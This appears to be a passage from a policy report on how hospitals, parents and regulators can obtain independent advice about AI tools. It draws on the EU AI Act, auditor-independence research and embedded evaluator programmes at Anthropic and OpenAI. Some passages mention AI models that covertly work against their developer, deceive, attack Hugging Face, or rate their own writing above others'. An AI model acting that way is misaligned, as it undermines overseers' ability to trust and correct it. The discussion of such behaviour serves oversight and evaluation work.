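Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with the information that passes along the supply chain from developer to deployer. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build the model into their own products enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the size of the inputs it accepts and where its training data came from. Evaluation results are not specifically on the list, so a company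 could receive everything required and still not know how often the model misreads handwriting.

This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

Article 53 provides documents to those who build products on top of a model, including a hospital that builds its own letter reader, but not to a hospital that buys a finished tool. Article 13 is more useful to the buyer because it requires the supplier of a high-risk system to explain clearly in its instructions the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it becomes dangerous, and how people should supervise it. Where appropriate, the supplier must also explain how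 well the system works for particular groups of people.

Article 13 was due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it until December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tool that only transcribes letters may fall into neither group and so never be covered.

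Until then, a hospital can copy Article 13's list into its purchasing contract. Large hospitals have enough bargaining power to insist on this, and a professional body could write a standard clause for the smaller ones.

### Doctors who receive the warning

Medicine has long relied on doctors to receive complicated drug warnings on behalf of their patients. Under the American "learned intermediary" rule, a prescription drug's maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. The doctor knows the patient's other illnesses and medicines, so can decide which of forty listed side effects matter for that patient.

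The rule depends on a doctor making that decision. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a baby in Texas got polio after a nurse at a public clinic gave her an oral vaccine. Because no doctor had considered her case, a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer could not rely on a doctor's judgement and should have made sure the warning reached the family. Some courts have made similar exceptions for contraceptives and for drugs advertised directly to patients.

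The same test works for AI. If a doctor understands an AI tool's weaknesses and can decide not to use it for a particular patient, the supplier may reasonably send her the detailed warning. If the hospital has built the tool into its records system and she can't turn it off, she can't act on the warning for the patient, so it should go to whoever can change the system. A chatbot's users usually have no intermediary, so its developer has to warn them directly.

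The rule could let developers shift the blame. For example, a developer might send a 300-page system card to a hospital's purchasing office and later claim to have warned the doctors. A hospital should name someone to receive these warnings and give that person the time to read them and the authority to stop the tool's use.

### Advisers who must act for the client

A doctor also has a duty to the patient that the seller of an AI system doesn't have to the buyer. The law on investment advice offers a model for creating such a duty. Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is a fiduciary, someone who must put the client's interests first. According to the SEC's 2019 guidance, the adviser must understand the client's goals, recommend what is in the client's best interest, and keep monitoring for as long as the relationship requires. The adviser must also eliminate conflicts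 of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

The duty grew out of abuses like the one in a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1963. A firm had bought shares, recommended them to its newsletter's readers as long-term investments, and sold its own when the price rose. The advice might have been sound, but readers could not judge it properly without knowing that the firm would profit if they followed it.

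An AI consultant generally owes a hospital only what their contract states. The contract could therefore include a fiduciary duty to act in the hospital's interest, take no commission from suppliers and disclose any other business with them. It should also require the consultant to recommend buying nothing if none of the tools is good enough, because a consultant who earns money only from installing AI systems is unlikely to volunteer that advice.

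### Who could do the job?

Seven kinds of adviser are available, with different strengths:

| Adviser | Competence | Access | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Know models well, but not hospitals or schools | Sometimes deep, if the developer agrees | Sell no models, but need developers' cooperation | Mostly their reputation |
| Government institutes | Strong on security, less on everyday uses | Often before release, by agreement | Free of developers' money, but exposed to politics | Ministers and legislators |
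| Professional and accreditation bodies | Know the work, but are new to AI | Members' experience | Often funded by the people they oversee | Members and regulators |
| Insurers | Good at pricing familiar losses | Claims records | Want fewer claims, whatever the user needs | Contracts and insurance regulators |
| Consumer groups | Know how families use products | The public version | Depends on their funding | Readers and donors |
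| Consultants | Varies greatly | The client's own data and staff | Good only if suppliers don't pay them | Their contract |
| AI systems | Quick at reading long documents, but make mistakes | Public documents and what the user provides | Often made by a company with a product to sell | None of their own |

The best advisers for a hospital are probably an accreditation body for general standards and a consultant for local testing. The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 American healthcare organisations and programmes, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025 that recommends testing AI tools locally and monitoring them afterwards. But accreditation has a modest record. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) compared about 4,400 US hospitals and found that patients were about as likely to die within 30 days at accredited hospitals as at those that state inspectors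 reviewed. A hospital's own error rates would therefore still need checking even if it had a certificate for good AI practice.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers the kind of method consultants need. It distinguishes an audit, which checks a system's results after the fact, from assurance, which also examines how people built and run the system and suggests improvements along the way. In this method, an outsider works out who is responsible for each stage, interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and scores the system against a list of good practices.

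Kim and colleagues tried this method on a large private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They found problems specific to each, and six experienced practitioners thought the method promising. But the researchers were testing their own method on only two cases, so they can't yet show that it leads to better decisions. The method is most useful as a list of questions for a hospital to ask its consultant.

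Lawyers already advise deployers. The law firm Fenwick responded to June's executive order with *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, which recommends designing products so that a company can switch models, and not promising customers features from an unreleased model. This is good advice about contracts and supply, but a lawyer can't tell a hospital, for example, whether the replacement model can read handwriting.

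Government institutes can run tests that few others can, such as measuring a model's ability to attack a network. They rarely study whether a tool suits a clinic or a classroom, and the institutes that understand local conditions may have little control over the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute designed tests about fraud and translated data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running any models.

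The projects in which African researchers designed the tests but did not control the computers, money or model access were at most partly independent. A Nairobi hospital choosing a tool for Kiswahili letters needs local evaluators who can repeat a test when a new version comes out, without waiting for a foreign partner to fund it.

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they have an incentive to assess AI systems carefully. An insurer might charge a hospital less if a nurse checks an AI tool's work. But insurers have less reason to look for problems that may not lead to claims, such as a tool that quietly wastes doctors' time. Some insurers have sought permission to exclude AI from their policies, which would remove their incentive to assess it. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on those requests quickly so that companies know what their insurance covers.

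Parents need different help. A consumer group can test a chatbot and explain the result simply, and the child's doctor or therapist can say whether it matters for this child. The doctor doesn't need to understand the model to do this. If the group reports that a chatbot readily discusses extreme diets, the doctor will know that a patient with an eating disorder shouldn't use it.

Asking an AI system for advice is cheap and already easy. It can find the relevant pages in a long system card, and a parent can ask it follow-up questions at any hour. But Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models could recognise their own writing and tended to rate it above other text that people judged equally good, so it would be unwise to let a company's chatbot decide between that company's product and a rival's. A user can ask which page supports each claim and read it, or put the same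 question to systems from two developers.

### Auditors who were paid to look away

The experts who check developers' claims need independence as much as the consultants do, and the best evidence on how to secure that independence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Starting in 1996, the state required many polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client.

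In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to those plants, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. A separate team repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

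Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met a limit. The plants, especially the dirtiest ones, also cut their pollution.

The experiment tested all these changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. An auditor paid a fixed fee might do less work if they didn't expect anyone to repeat their measurements. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model is deceptive, because a second team can check the reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. But the old auditors mostly knew how to measure pollution and became much more truthful once they had a reason to be, so more training would not have solved the problem.

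### When advisers admit a conflict

An easier remedy is to let advisers keep a conflict of interest but require them to disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. One student examined a jar closely and advised another, who saw it only briefly from a distance and had to guess the value of the coins. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and in half of those cases the researchers told the guesser so.

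| | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for an accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| Adviser paid for a high guess, undisclosed | $20 | $17 |
| Adviser paid for a high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

The guessers discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but the advisers' exaggeration grew by more than the discount did, so disclosure made the guesses worse. The researchers suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, or felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned.

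The participants were students dealing with strangers, and a professional adviser with a reputation to protect may behave better. Disclosure helped in later experiments by Sah and Loewenstein (2014), where advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest and more of them refused if they had to disclose it. So disclosure rules are most useful when advisers can realistically turn down conflicted work, and they work badly when treated as permission to accept it.

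### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which evaluators cannot learn by sending prompts to a model.

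In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six people, according to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026), and can publish its conclusions, except for limited sensitive information. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators:

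| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a later test of its monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
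| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

A hospital's advisers can use these projects to judge whether to believe the developer, though none of the projects will identify which tool the hospital should buy. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests often miss deception, for example, a consultant would have reason to discount a reassuring result in OpenAI's next system card.

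The evaluators' access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, and quoted the founder of a safety group who thought only two of them could really talk to employees. Apollo must tell OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

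These arrangements come closest to the Gujarat reforms in how evaluators are funded. METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It is funded mainly by donations and can't accept any from employees of the leading AI companies. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace costs but pays it nothing else. But METR still uses free tokens from developers, and no evaluator can do this work if the company withdraws its access. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it, and METR meets the requirement on shares more easily than the one on dependence.

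Goodfire's independence is less clear. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work. Goodfire's findings will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, so it may be better to treat the firm as a specialist supplier than as an auditor.

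Each company chose its own evaluators, as companies did under the old Gujarat system. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff. It has to screen them for security, but a company that picks its examiners can pass over the most troublesome ones next time. There are too few qualified groups for a random draw among hundreds, but a system like the one Anthropic proposed in June could still assign the existing groups to developers and rotate them every year or two. A levy on all the developers could pay for it.

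Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline the audit. The criticism is fair, although few people understand these models well and many of them know one another. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but the coin experiment suggests that disclosure isn't enough, because readers can't tell how much to discount the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, which would at least remove the most obvious conflicts of interest.

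### What the public doesn't get to read

Redactions are the biggest weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, METR noted few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The public may be able to check less of evaluators' work as evaluators see more confidential information.

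A committee of the British Parliament asked to see the redacted material. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on December 4. White repeated METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

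Anthropic's reason is serious because publishing a faster way to build powerful models could spread the danger that METR was there to assess. But a company that wanted to protect a commercial lead would give the same reason. An outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered for a particular passage.

OpenAI's terms have similar limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

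Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such a model might be the most important one it examines, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released either. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take complaints to it directly. The committee has authority over the company but is still part of OpenAI's own structure.

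All developers should accept a rule that evaluators may disclose every redaction, but readers would still have to trust the evaluator about evidence they can't see. Gujarat's repeat measurements suggest a better solution. A second evaluator, which the company did not choose, could read the unredacted evidence under the same duty of secrecy and say publicly whether the evidence supports the first evaluator's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would go further and create a permanent "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the US board that inspects accounting firms.

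### Keeping the advice up to date

An adviser's work continues after a hospital signs a contract for an AI tool that summarises letters. Suppose a researcher later discovers that the underlying model often drops the word "not" when it summarises long letters. One company may have developed the model and another may have built the tool and sold it to the hospital. Both companies and the hospital have to hear about the flaw before a nurse using the tool can know to check for it.

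No one is reliably responsible for passing on reports of AI flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting them. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Organisations that receive a report don't normally share it with everyone affected, so a researcher who finds a flaw in several developers' models has to tell each of them separately. The forms differ widely in what they require, from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on one for reporting attacks on AI systems. Many researchers didn't know some of the forms existed.

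Most of the forms also don't collect details that developers need. The same model may behave differently on its website, through an API or inside another company's product, so developers may be unable to act on a report that gives only the model's name. After consulting 49 experts, Longpre and colleagues built a form that collects these details and can send one report to several developers and public databases at once.

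This would be a clear improvement for researchers and developers, but a hospital should not have to watch a database for flaws in a model whose name it may not know. The supplier of the letter reader should have to tell its customers promptly which versions the flaw affects and what to do until it is fixed. The hospital can put this duty in the contract, and also require the supplier to name the underlying model and give notice before changing it. A professional body could then warn its other members, including clinics that bought the same model inside a different product.

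Repairs can also arrive late. Hayes and colleagues point out that if a fix is part of a new model, the government's 30-day review could leave companies with the flaw for an extra month. A developer might avoid this by repairing the old model or adding a filter. If it can't, the adviser's job is to suggest a temporary measure, such as having a nurse read the long letters herself.

Parents don't have a contract that guarantees them a warning. A consumer group that has recommended a chatbot should therefore put a date and version on its advice, retest the chatbot after major changes, and withdraw the recommendation if it can't do so. The company should notify parents inside the app when a serious flaw affects children, because few parents will reread a review they read a year ago.
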